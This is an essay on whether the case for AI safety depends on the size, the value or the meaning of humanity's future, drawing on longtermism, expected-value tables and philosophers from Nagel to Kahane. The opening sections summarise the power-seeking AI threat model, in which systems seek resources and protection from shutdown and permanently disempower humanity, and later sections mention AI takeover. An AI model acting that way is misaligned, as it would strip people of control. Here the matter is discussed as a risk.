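# Whether the case for AI safety rests on the size or the value of what is at stake

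## How size, value and meaning differ

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. The gravest concern in the field is that systems more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. People who want far more money and effort devoted to the problem often point to how much is at stake, since future people could vastly outnumber everyone who has lived so far if humanity survives. That claim is about size and leaves open whether those future lives would be good. Even a future full of pleasant lives might lack whatever makes a life, or a history, worth caring about.

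### The case for AI safety, and what longtermism adds

80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, splits the case into five claims. Humans will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Such systems may seek power, since money, computing resources and protection from shutdown help with almost any goal. They could succeed and permanently disempower humanity. Developers might build them without enough safeguards anyway, because they misjudge the danger or fear losing a race. Finally, the problem is tractable and neglected, meaning that more work would help and few people are doing it. The first four claims describe a danger, but people have a reason to spend money on reducing it only if the fifth is also true.

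Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts, they report, take seriously outcomes as severe as the extinction of humanity, while others find such outcomes implausible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has much the same definition, and adds that people could also bring the situation about on purpose, by releasing highly autonomous systems. Nobody has a settled probability for any of this. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked reviewers in 2021 for the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, their answers, as 80,000 Hours relates, ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. (An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent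 loss of most of the value the future could have had.)

None of the five claims mentions the distant future. A person who cares only about family and neighbours could accept them all and want AI safety work done.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) describes longtermism as roughly the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends a stronger view, that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today.

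80,000 Hours' *Longtermism* bases the ordinary version of the argument on three premises: future lives matter, there could be a vast number of them, and people today can affect how they go. The guide supports the first with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone leaves broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later. It seems to make no moral difference that the child did not exist when the glass was left there. For the second premise, the guide supposes eight billion people in each century for the next 500 million years, or about forty quadrillion lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates, which allow for settling space, are higher.

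The claim about how many people could exist and the moral premise need separate support, because a reader can accept the first and still reject the second. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley first observe that an astronomical number of people could exist, then add the claim that all the consequences of an action matter, whenever they happen.

### Three different properties of an outcome

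Size, or scale, is how much of something an outcome contains, such as how many lives, years or galaxies. For example, a census measures the size of a city's population, but not whether the people have enough to eat.

Value is how good or bad an outcome is, and it can be positive, zero or negative whatever the outcome's size. A two-week holiday spent ill in bed is longer than a good weekend away but worth less, and its value may be negative.

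Philosophers who compare whole populations have to decide how to combine the number of people with the quality of their lives. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives the simplest rule, the "total view", on which the value of a world is the number of people multiplied by their average quality of life. A world of 100 people at level 10 and a world of 200 people at level 5 are then equally good, at 1,000 each. On the rival "average view", only the average quality of life counts, so the smaller world is twice as good. How much the number of people matters therefore depends on which view one accepts.

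Meaning is harder to define. Here it refers to what makes a life, a project or a history worthwhile, or worth caring about, in a way that pleasure and welfare alone may not capture. For example, a parent who stays up all night with a sick child has an unpleasant night, but few people would call it meaningless.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), revised in June 2026, reports wide agreement that meaning in a person's life is good for its own sake, comes in degrees, and differs from both happiness and acting rightly. The standard illustration of how it differs from happiness is Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that feeds its user a lifetime of agreeable experiences. A life in the machine could be happy, but very few philosophers think it a good candidate for a meaningful one. Conversely, the fame of Van Gogh's paintings after his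 death seems to add meaning to his life, though it came too late to do him any good. Philosophers have many competing theories of what meaning consists in.

Even if meaning is good for its own sake, and therefore a kind of value, there are two reasons to keep a separate word for it. First, writers on the long-term future mostly use "value" for welfare. Greaves and MacAskill, for instance, equate it with total welfare in their main argument and relax that assumption later. A galaxy of people in experience machines might score very well on that measure even if their lives had little meaning. Second, some meaning may belong to a species or a tradition as a whole, so no average over separate lives would include it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related distinction between meaning *in* life, which a person's life can have, and the meaning *of* life, which concerns humanity as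 such.

### Whose lives count

*How important is population ethics* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, describes two people, Lucia and Leo, who never meet. If they had met, they would have had a daughter, Linda, who would have lived happily. The question is whether the world is any worse without her.

On an impersonal view, it is worse, other things being equal, if someone who would have had a good life never exists, because the good lives of possible people are part of what is at stake. On a person-affecting view, only effects on particular people count, so this is not worse, since there is no one for whom anything went badly. The philosopher Jan Narveson summarized the second view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

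Some person-affecting views still give us reason to care about future people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley sorts these views by whom they treat as "extra", meaning people whose welfare matters less or in a different way. Presentists treat everyone who does not exist yet as extra, including the child in Parfit's wood. Necessitarians treat people as extra only if their existence depends on the choice at hand. If the child will be born whether or not someone buries the glass, a necessitarian has every reason to bury it.

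The narrowest version of the person-affecting view, which counts only people now alive, has become important to the debate about AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses it to ask when to build AI that far surpasses people, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work on the far future helped to found longtermism. Whether someone counts future people can evidently change what they recommend, as well as how strongly they recommend it.

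### A formula for the gain

Safety work changes the odds of different outcomes, so its benefit has to be an expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, a raffle ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a £200 prize has an expected value of £2. That is the average amount such tickets pay, although no single ticket pays £2.

For work that makes human survival more likely, the sum reduces to

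**gain = change in probability × number of lives × average value of a life**

Thornley uses this arithmetic in an example. A donor has $4,500. Giving it to a malaria charity would save one child, who would live another 70 good years. Giving it to an organisation that works against nuclear catastrophe would raise the chance that humanity survives the century by one in ten quadrillion, and survival would bring a hundred quadrillion good lives of 70 years each. Multiplying gives ten expected lives, or 700 years, so the second gift appears to do ten times as much good. Thornley thinks the most natural way to resist this conclusion is to deny that years lived by people who might never exist count in the same way as the child's.

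This example uses invented numbers to show what each term does. Suppose a safety project lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000, survival would mean a trillion lives in all, and an average life is worth 50 units, on a scale where zero is a life with equal good and bad.

| What changes | Change in probability | Number of lives | Average value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 10,000 | 1 trillion | 50 | 5 billion |
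| Count only people now alive | 1 in 10,000 | 8 billion | 50 | 40 million |
| Average life is neutral | 1 in 10,000 | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |
| Average life is bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 trillion | −10 | −1 billion |

Cutting the size makes the gain 125 times smaller, but it is still a gain. Forty million units is equivalent to 800,000 whole lives, and most people would give up a good deal for that. The 40 million is a little high, since people now alive have already lived part of their lives. If half remains on average, the figure is 20 million.

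Changing the average value of future lives can turn a benefit into a harm, which changing the number of lives cannot do. If the average is zero, the total is zero however many lives there are. If it is negative, the project does harm, and a larger future increases that harm. With a thousand times as many lives, a loss of one billion becomes a loss of one trillion. The size of the future is therefore no reassurance to someone who doubts that it will be good. Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for extinction explicitly assumes that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare".

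The formula is crude in at least two ways. It measures only what lives contain, so a gain of zero does not make it acceptable to let everyone be killed; on most moral views, there are other reasons not to kill. It also compares survival with an empty future, which fits extinction by asteroid better than it fits AI. Greaves and MacAskill point out that after an AI takeover, the systems in charge might settle the stars, and the future could hold an immense population, possibly of AIs whose welfare matters. In that case, the catastrophe would make the future less valuable without making it smaller.

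For a case like that, the last term must be the *difference* between two averages. Suppose a trillion lives follow either way, with an average value of −10 if people stay in charge and −30 if they do not. The same change in probability then produces a gain of 2 billion units, even though both futures are bad. This is why Greaves and MacAskill think their argument about AI can hold even if we are pessimistic about the future, whereas an argument for preventing extinction alone would fail.

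### Three questions, and two senses of "depends on"

Any argument that appeals to large stakes can now face three questions.

1. Does the conclusion survive if the size is cut, for example to the people now alive?
2. Does it survive if the value is changed, to zero, to something negative, or to a different account of what is good?
3. Does it say anything about meaning?

Meaning differs in kind from size and value because the formula has no term for it. An argument can be sound without addressing meaning at all.

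A "no" to either of the first two questions suggests that the argument depends on the premise that was removed. But "depends on" can mean that the argument fails without the premise, or only that it is weaker without it. Suppose a jury convicts a man of burglary, and his fingerprints were on the window. If the fingerprints were the only evidence, he would have gone free without them. If two neighbours also saw him climb in, the fingerprints strengthened the case, but the jury would have convicted him anyway.

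The vast size of the future could be necessary to the case for AI safety, or it could only strengthen it. 80,000 Hours agrees that people can support work to prevent extinction without accepting longtermism, since the work would benefit people alive today, but holds that the weight they give to future generations may decide how they rank it against other causes, such as global health. The essay *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* values a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at about 7,000 lives, without counting future people. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* thinks that reducing existential risk is a contender for the top cause on present lives alone, but not clearly the top one, and that giving longtermism moderate weight is enough to put it first. On this view, the size of the future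 strengthens the claim that the work is very good and may be necessary for the claim that it is best.

Whether the case for AI safety depends on the number of future people also depends on the other terms in the formula. Greaves and MacAskill suppose, conservatively, that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent one such catastrophe in a hundred. If there are a hundred trillion lives to come, the lowest of their three estimates, every $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves 0.025 lives. If the calculation includes only the eight billion people now alive, the AI figure falls to 0.008 lives, about a third of the bednet figure, so on these numbers AI safety is the better buy only if future people count. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the median answer for an "extremely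 bad" outcome in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, $100 saves 0.4 lives among people now alive, sixteen times the bednet figure.

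## Whether living forever would make a life meaningful

The formula for the gain has no term for meaning. But perhaps a large enough future would be meaningful, and therefore worthwhile, simply because it lasted so long or contained so many lives. The easiest way to test this idea is to ask whether one person's life would be meaningful just because it never ended. Many people who find life pointless blame death, so they seem to think an endless life might be meaningful.

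### A million years and eternity

Thomas Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, tries to explain why people sometimes feel that life is absurd, and begins by rejecting the usual reasons. One is that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. Nagel answers that if a gap of a million years stops today's events from mattering then, it also stops the events of that time from mattering now. So we need not mind now that our actions won't matter then.

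If someone's happiness matters today and that does not stop life being absurd, it is hard to see why its mattering in a million years would. The distant future could make the difference only if whether something matters in a million years depends on whether it matters at all. But then nobody can start from the premise that nothing will matter in a million years. To know that a person's misery today will not matter then, we would already have to know that it does not matter at all, which is what the argument was meant to establish.

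Nagel suggests that a life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted for eternity. He adds that if we are absurd at our present size, we would be no less absurd if we filled the universe, whether because we had grown or the universe had shrunk.

Another common complaint is that death leaves our reasons without a final justification. People work to pay for food and housing, which keep them alive to do more work, and then they die. Nagel replies that chains of reasons often end within life. Nobody needs a further purpose to take aspirin for a headache, or to stop a child from touching a hot stove. If a reason counted only when a further reason justified it, an endless chain would not help, since every reason in it would need another.

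Nagel also does not think that people can get meaning from serving something larger than themselves. If we learned that breeders had developed the human race as food for some other species, we would have a role in a larger enterprise, but it is not clear how that would make our lives meaningful to us. The larger purposes people usually cite, such as the progress of history or the glory of God, are more attractive, but Nagel thinks we can doubt them in the same way as we doubt our private aims. A long and populous human future is presumably another such purpose. On his view, helping to bring it about could make a person's life significant only if that future were itself significant.

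Nagel also thinks life is absurd, but for a different reason. People take their lives very seriously, yet they can always step back and see everything they are serious about as arbitrary. A mouse also works hard to stay alive, but its life is not absurd because it cannot step back in this way. Nagel treats talk of our small size and short lives as a metaphor for this backward step. The French writer Albert Camus had blamed the world for failing to meet our demand for meaning. Nagel replies that the same doubts could arise in any conceivable world that contained us, including one without death.

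Absurdity in this sense is not quite the same as meaninglessness. Nagel says that someone who drifted along on impulse might have a less absurd life than most, but not a meaningful one. So even if an endless life would still be absurd, it might have some kind of meaning that ours lack.

In *Revisiting Thomas Nagel on the Absurdity of Life*, Danaher (2013) finds two more gaps. First, comparing seventy years with eternity assumes that an endless life would be the same sort of life, only longer, but knowing that one will never die might change it a good deal. Second, living forever might be necessary for meaning even if it is not enough, just as a car needs petrol even though petrol will not move a car that has no engine.

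### Endless labour and endless boredom

For Nagel, length makes no difference to whether a life is absurd. Two other well-known examples show more about what endlessness does.

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and each time it rolls back down. In *The Meaning of Life*, Richard Taylor (1970) changes one detail of the story at a time to find out what makes this existence meaningless. Shrinking the stone to a pebble does not help, so the hardship is not the cause. Giving Sisyphus a different stone each time does not help either. But if the stones stayed at the top and became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, his labour would have a point, even if it took just as long. His existence is therefore meaningless because nothing comes of the work. Its endlessness makes this worse, since wasted effort looks less bleak if the person eventually moves on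 to something more promising.

Taylor then imagines that the gods give Sisyphus a compulsive desire to roll stones and change nothing else. At first he says that this life is as meaningless as before. He then returns to the temple example and imagines that Sisyphus finishes the temple and has all eternity to look at it. Taylor decides that this would be infinitely boring, and that Sisyphus was better off with the strange desire, because he always had something to do and wanted to do it. In his view, even a permanent achievement does not make the endless time after it worthwhile.

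Susan Wolf disputes this conclusion, objecting that rolling the stone remains futile however much Sisyphus enjoys it. Persson and Savulescu (2019) side with Taylor in *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*. They see no good reason why benefiting someone else could add meaning to a life but benefiting oneself could not.

Taylor applies the lesson to whole species. In certain caves in New Zealand, glow worms spend months trapping insects, then turn into winged adults that live for a day or two, just long enough to lay eggs. This has gone on for millions of years. He thinks that human generations, seen from a distance, do much the same, although each differs somewhat from the last because people have a history. Another hundred million years of this would not give the process a point it lacks now. From the inside, however, each generation would have its own work to do and would want to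 do it, and Taylor thinks this is all the meaning there is, or that anyone should want.

In a 1973 essay on immortality, the British philosopher Bernard Williams starts from a life that is going well. He discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who takes an elixir of life at 42 and stays that age for three hundred years. By the end, everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. Williams explains her boredom with the idea of a "categorical" desire, one that gives a person a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to see her children grow up. Wanting a comfortable bed for as long as she happens to be alive doesn't give her such a reason. Williams thinks that a person with a settled character would eventually use up her categorical desires. If her character changed enough to provide new ones, it is unclear why she should now look forward to a life built around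 them.

The Makropulos case suggests that length could spoil a good life, a possibility missing from Nagel's argument. It is much less certain that length would spoil *every* good life. Persson and Savulescu see no reason why an indefinitely long life could not stay happy, since the world seems inexhaustible to a curious person, who could also induce partial amnesia now and then to make old pleasures fresh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers think the amnesia would make things worse, like having dementia and telling the same stories again. The entry also raises a doubt about whether boredom destroys meaning at all, since someone who volunteered to be bored forever so that others would not be might well be making a meaningful sacrifice.

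Living forever may also deprive a life of its shape. Some philosophers think a meaningful life, like a novel, needs a beginning, a middle and an end. John Martin Fischer replies that an immortal life could be more like a series of short stories, each building on the ones before.

These worries all concern one person who lives indefinitely. The vast futures in the case for longtermism could consist of a great many people with lives of ordinary length, who would see their own children grow up for the first time. Whatever bored Elina Makropulos at 342 would not have bored a baby born in the year she died. The Makropulos case therefore bears on radical life extension, but very little on whether it would be good for humanity to last.

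### The case that life needs immortality

William Lane Craig, an American philosopher and defender of Christianity, holds that death robs life of ultimate significance unless God exists. In *The Absurdity of Life Without God* (Craig, 1994), he allows that a mortal person's life can matter *relative* to other events, for example by influencing history. But he argues that it can matter ultimately only if those events are themselves significant, and the universe is heading toward a state with no light, heat or life. The final result would have been the same if the Big Bang had never happened. He concludes that the work of scientists, doctors and diplomats makes no ultimate difference, and that mankind is no more significant than a swarm of mosquitoes.

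Craig explicitly denies that immortality is enough to make life meaningful. His essay retells a science-fiction story about an astronaut marooned on a barren rock with two vials, one of poison and one of a potion for immortality. The astronaut means to drink the poison but drinks the potion by mistake, condemning himself to a pointless existence that will never end. "Mere duration of existence does not make that existence meaningful," Craig writes, and he holds that people need God as well.

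Craig (2010), in *Is Life Absurd without God?*, repeats the point in answer to a reader who had quoted Nagel. He agrees with Nagel that stretching our lives through all of space and time would not give them ultimate significance, but complains that Nagel has confused a necessary condition with a sufficient one. In *Transhumanism and the Meaning of Life*, Craig adds that God and immortality together are probably sufficient. Another reader asked how the present second could be special if an infinite number were still to come. Craig (2024), in *Is Eternal Existence Meaningless?*, replied that the present second matters because of its part in God's plan and its moral value, neither of which depends on how many seconds there are.

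Craig and Nagel disagree about whether living forever is necessary for a meaningful life. Craig accuses Nagel of using "matter" in two senses, "is important" and "makes a difference". He points out that to find out whether an event a million years from now makes a difference, we should look at what happens after it. Looking for its effects on today would be silly, since causes come before their effects. This seems a fair criticism of Nagel's first argument, and Danaher similarly complains that the word is vague. But it does not answer Nagel's other question, which is why having effects later should make something important enough if it isn't important enough now.

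Craig's own argument is too quick to equate making a difference with changing how everything ends. A nurse who gives a patient one night without pain has made a difference to that night, even though she has not changed the last state of the universe, and it is hard to see why only the last state should count. Kurt Baier, as Landau relates in *Perfectionism and Non-Perfectionism in Camus's Myth of Sisyphus*, compared such demands to refusing to call anything tall unless it is infinitely tall.

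Craig replies to examples like the nurse that there are no objective moral values without God, so nobody may appeal to the value of relieving pain or of winning the Second World War. But then his argument depends mostly on this claim about values and rather little on immortality. If the claim is true, an atheist's life would lack ultimate meaning however long it lasted, and if it is false, the nurse's work can matter even though it leaves no trace.

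Craig wants God to guarantee that justice is done in the end. Betenson argues in *Fairness and Futility* that if God guarantees this, our own actions make no causal difference to it, so life would be futile if God *does* exist.

Most philosophers who connect meaning with God or the soul now tend to defend the milder view that a finite life can have some meaning, though eternity would make a much greater meaning possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they find it hard to deny that Albert Einstein and Nelson Mandela had meaningful lives even if neither God nor an afterlife exists.

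On Craig's stricter view, even a very long future would not give humanity meaning, because it would still end. Craig cites with approval Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that a few hours or a few years make no difference once one has lost eternity, and the same reasoning applies to a trillion years. By this standard, neither a civilisation that dies next week nor one that survives until the last star burns out has any ultimate significance.

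### Meaning as a matter of degree

Persson and Savulescu think that the worry about our place in the cosmos contains considerable truth, but that people exaggerate it. On their account, a life has meaning for the person who leads it if that person intentionally produces more good than bad, for themselves or for others. A snail that crawls into a bomb and jams it saves everyone nearby, but its life has no meaning for it because it didn't intend to save them. Meaning comes in degrees because people can produce more or less good.

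Persson and Savulescu's main example of the exaggeration is Leo Tolstoy. At about fifty he was famous and rich and had a large family, but he came to feel that none of it had any meaning because death would destroy it all. They reply that a thing doesn't need to last forever to have value, just as it doesn't need to be infinitely wide. Perhaps only something endless could have *infinite* value, but finite value is enough for some meaning.

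Persson and Savulescu also explain why so many people have felt as Tolstoy did. Someone thinking about the rest of their own life will care a great deal whether the next few decades are happy. Compared with the billions of years for which that person will be dead, those decades look so small that they may seem worthless. But the comparison doesn't reduce their value, and happiness in those decades is still better than misery. Persson and Savulescu find some comfort in the comparison, because some people have much less meaningful lives than others through no fault of their own, and on that timescale the gap between them nearly disappears.

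On this account, more time would make a life more meaningful if the person used it well. Persson and Savulescu say that our lives would be "vastly more meaningful" if they resulted in something of infinite value. So one can deny that a life must last forever to be meaningful and still accept that an endless good life would have more meaning than a short one.

### Whether more of a good thing is better

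Nagel assumes that absurdity accumulates over time when he remarks that an absurd life would become infinitely absurd if it went on forever. If bad features can accumulate, perhaps good ones can too. Suppose that each year of a life contributes a fixed amount. At zero a year, the total stays at zero however long the life is, as it did for lives in the formula for the gain. At one unit a year, seventy years come to 70 and seventy million come to 70 million. Length only multiplies what each year contributes. Nagel's argument therefore shows that being endless does not by itself make a life meaningful, but it does not refute the claim that if something is good, more of it is better.

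Longtermists need only the second claim, since Greaves and MacAskill assume that future lives will be good rather than deriving this from how many there will be. To use Nagel against them, a critic has to show that those lives would be worth nothing, or that goods of this kind do not add up.

The value of a life might not grow in proportion to its length. Suppose the first century is worth 100 units, and each later century is worth half as much as the one before. Every extra century still makes the life better, but the total never goes above 200, even if the life never ends. The Makropulos case describes something worse. If the first three centuries are worth 100, 50 and 25, and boredom then makes every further century worth −10, the total peaks at 175 after three hundred years and falls below zero 1,800 years later. Which pattern is right depends on what fills the time, so knowing only that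 a life is endless is not enough to tell even whether its length is good for the person.

Philosophers often assume that welfare adds up over time, though some dispute this. The assumption is more doubtful for meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing tendency to object to theories that treat a life as a container for separate bits of meaning. In the film *Groundhog Day*, a man lives through the same day again and again. Even if he spent each one helping people, the repetition would seem to leave his life less meaningful than it could be. The order of events also seems to matter. A life in which early failures lead to growth may have more meaning than one with the same episodes in reverse, even though the episodes would add up to the same total.

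Some philosophers go further and say that only a whole life can have meaning, because later facts can overturn our judgement of any part. Taking an axe from a madman looks meaningful until we learn that he then picked up a machine gun. Others, especially consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, care less about the shape of a life than about the good it does. On their view, a doctor who cures two thousand patients has probably done something more meaningful than one who cures a thousand, whatever story we tell about either career. It seems likely that both sides are partly right, and that some sources of meaning add up while others do not. A doctor can keep curing patients for as long as there are any, but a reconciliation between two brothers does not become twice as meaningful because they live twice as long afterwards.

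An objection sent to Craig, which appears in Reasonable Faith's *Is Life Absurd without God?*, compares life to a great performance of *King Lear*, which lasts only a few hours and would become unbearable if it went on forever. This is a good reason to doubt that a longer life always has more meaning, but a poor reason to doubt that more lives do. A thousand-hour *King Lear* would be a worse play, but a theatre could perform the ordinary version for a thousand different audiences without spoiling it for any of them. So even if extending a life doesn't always add meaning, two meaningful lives might still contain more meaning than one. It is harder to say whether humanity's history as a whole could have a meaning beyond the total in individual lives, and whether a longer history would have more of it. Philosophers have so far said much less about these questions.

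## Whether a vast universe makes humanity insignificant

The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013) that the size of the universe is irrelevant to whether humanity matters, and that humanity might even be the most important thing in it. Humanity can seem too small to matter because the observable universe is at least 93 billion light years across and contains roughly 300 sextillion stars, and people live near only one of them. If that made humanity negligible, a disaster that killed everyone on Earth would be negligible too, and there would be little point in working hard to prevent it.

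### Why size does not change value

Kahane starts with intrinsic value, which a thing has because of what it is like in itself. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so the same pain is equally bad in a giant or a Lilliputian, and in a tiny universe or an infinite one. Our position in space doesn't matter either. Kahane points out that Dante's *Inferno* puts Satan at the exact centre of the universe, which counts against the common claim that Copernicus humbled humanity by moving the Earth away from the centre.

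The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote bitterly in his youth about our "petty planet", but later said there is no reason to worship size, since Isaac Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus. His younger colleague Frank Ramsey said the vastness of the heavens did not make him feel humble, because stars cannot think or love, and that he took no credit for his own size, which was nearly seventeen stone.

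These remarks suggest that small things can have value. They do not yet show that humanity is important, because something can have value and still be too minor to deserve notice.

### How significance differs from value

Kahane uses "significance" for how much attention and concern something deserves, given everything else of value in view. People who call something insignificant seldom mean that it has no value at all. A stain on a good suit is a pity, but someone who has just witnessed a terrible accident should not be thinking about it. A tragedy might fill several pages of the *Didcot Gazette*, get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and be missing from a history of England. It was just as bad for the victims in all three cases, but its significance falls as more things of value come into view.

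Cosmic significance is the attention something deserves when everything is in view. Kahane suggests that people feel insignificant because they imagine humanity competing for attention with the whole universe. But almost all of the universe is empty, and empty space deserves no attention. A person in agony deserves no less concern in a vast empty hall than in a closet, and becomes one among many only when the hall is full of other people suffering.

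Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, turns the idea into a formula:

**significance = value of the thing ÷ value of everything in view**

He imagines a universe the size of a football field in which one child is being tortured and nothing else of value exists. The significance of the torture is 1, the highest possible, and it would still be 1 if the universe were the size of a bedroom. If ten thousand children are being tortured, the significance of each child's torture is 1 in 10,000, although no child suffers any less. The formula is rough, since it gives no answer if the good and bad things in view add up to zero. But it shows that significance is a share of total value, so adding other valuable things can reduce it but adding empty space can't.

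### The argument from being alone

*Importance, Value, and Causal Impact* (Kahane, 2021) sets out the main argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. How important something is in a given domain depends on how much difference it makes to the total intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain.
2. So how important something is in the universe depends on how much difference it makes to the total value of the universe, compared with other things.
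3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the total value of the universe is the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is of immense cosmic importance.

To reach a conclusion about humans in particular, the argument also needs the premise that human lives and achievements have much more value than those of other animals. The philosopher David Benatar objects to Kahane's argument on the grounds that toads would also be cosmically impressive. Kahane accepts this, and thinks that if there is no life anywhere else, a toad really is an astonishing thing to hold in one's hand.

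A harder problem is that living things may not be the only things with value. The philosopher G. E. Moore once held that natural beauty has a little value even if nobody ever sees it. There may be trillions of beautiful canyons on other planets, and their combined value could exceed that of everything on Earth. Kahane thinks it would be absurd to feel insignificant because of these canyons. He concludes that either unseen canyons have no value, or no quantity of them could outweigh beings who think and feel. Someone who believes that value always adds up cannot take the second option, so they must either say that unseen canyons have no value or accept that enough of them could outweigh such beings.

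Kahane expects that if there are other civilisations, there are very many. Humanity's share of the total would then be minute, and our survival would make little difference on the cosmic scale. Even if humanity is the most important thing in the universe, almost none of its members are important, because each is one of billions. "Insignificance is other people," Kahane writes, adapting Sartre. The later paper allows for a few exceptions, such as the Buddha and Nelson Mandela.

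A perfect God would also reduce our share of all value to almost nothing. Craig thinks people need God to have ultimate significance, but in Kahane's sense of significance, they could be central only if God does not exist.

### Whether significance requires power

In *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, Hughes (2017) doubts that Kahane has explained the feeling of insignificance. Writers who describe the feeling dwell on how small and brief we are and hardly ever mention other civilisations. Hughes feels no better when he imagines that the universe is barren. He thinks people are troubled by their lack of causal power, and that we would feel rather pleased with ourselves if we could steer distant stars to suit our purposes. Benatar similarly argues that we are cosmically insignificant because nothing we do has any effect beyond the Earth.

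Kahane replies by imagining a machine that can change the orbits of lifeless planets in faraway galaxies without making anything better or worse. It would give us enormous causal reach, but using it would be as pointless as Sisyphus's labour. For the same reason, a supernova is insignificant if it makes no difference to value, no matter how large it is or how far its effects spread.

Kahane adds that a part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. If a pleasant life ends in a few weeks of extreme agony, the life as a whole is much worse, although the agony doesn't change the years before it. In the same way, what happens on Earth could decide whether the universe is good or bad on the whole, even if it never affects any other planet.

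Hughes may well be right about what many people feel when they look at the stars. But he agrees that power is worth having only for what it can achieve, and concludes that we should not despair at lacking it. Kahane's seems the better account of what is worth caring about.

Meaning is different from both power and significance. Kahane says that the leader of an intergalactic civilisation could still wonder whether life was meaningful, and that many meaningful lives are not important in any interesting sense. Trisel (2019), in *How Human Life Matters in the Universe*, uses "significance" and "meaning" interchangeably and gives a different reply to Benatar, arguing that achievements such as Newton's laws of motion add value to the universe and give human life some cosmic meaning. On his account, individual lives build up humanity's meaning as bricks build up a wall, and this meaning doesn't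 depend on our being alone in the universe.

### Why extinction might be urgent

Like Persson and Savulescu, Kahane thinks that something can have value without lasting forever, so humanity's eventual extinction would not make everything pointless. He also responds more directly to Craig's claim that human life makes no ultimate difference, arguing that if we are alone, our extinction might end all value in the universe.

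Kahane concludes that if we are alone in the universe, our efforts to avert disaster have a "cosmic urgency", on top of people's ordinary reasons for wanting to stay alive. In that case, he thinks, humanity does not take its own existence seriously enough.

This argument doesn't directly depend on the physical size of the universe, and it would apply equally in Danaher's football field. Kahane says that a larger and emptier universe arguably makes us more special, but only because it makes life rarer. The argument doesn't depend on a huge human population either. If we are alone, life on Earth accounts for all the value there is, whether eight billion more people will live or many quadrillions.

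Changing the value of human life has a much greater effect, as it did in the formula for the gain. The fourth premise is only that life on Earth has intrinsic value, and Kahane notes that pessimists can accept it, since they think the value is negative. If we are alone and life on Earth is bad on balance, that life is still the most significant thing in the universe, and it makes the whole universe bad. It would then be urgent to improve life, but not simply to prolong it.

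### What other civilisations would change

In *Anybody Out There?*, Kahane (2016) imagines humanity destroying itself in a hundred years, perhaps with nuclear weapons. He calls this awful, with unthinkable suffering and billions of future lives lost. But if the universe is teeming with intelligent life, he writes, on the large scale "it just wouldn't be that much of a loss". He compares this to losing an early copy of *Hamlet* in a world where Elizabethan England had several other playwrights as good as Shakespeare. The play would be just as wonderful, but losing it would matter less.

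This argument moves from a claim about significance to a claim about loss, and one can be true without the other. Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 units and other civilisations will carry on whatever happens to us.

| Value elsewhere | Humanity's share of the total | Loss if humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 900 | 10% | 100 |
| 99,900 | 0.1% | 100 |

The last column is correct on any additive view, where the value of the world is the sum of what each individual contributes. Tarsney and Thomas (2020) explain in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that on such a view we can ignore everyone our choice does not affect. If X is better than Y, adding the same trillion distant aliens to both leaves X better by the same amount.

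People should base their decisions on how much would be lost. A firefighter who learns that a million other buildings are burning in distant countries has as much reason as before to rescue the family in front of her. The other fires would matter to her decision only if she could fight them instead. Significance, meaning a thing's share of the total value in view, is a useful guide when things compete for the same time or money, which is why it makes sense to forget a stained suit at the scene of an accident. But civilisations that we can't help or harm don't compete for anything we have. Significance is also a poor measure of how much to give up to save something. A snail alone in one universe and a flourishing civilisation alone in another would each have a 100% share of the value there, but losing the civilisation would be much worse.

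Another advantage of judging humanity's significance by what would be lost is that nobody needs to find out whether we are alone. One reader of Kahane's post complained that we never could, because we would have to search the entire universe.

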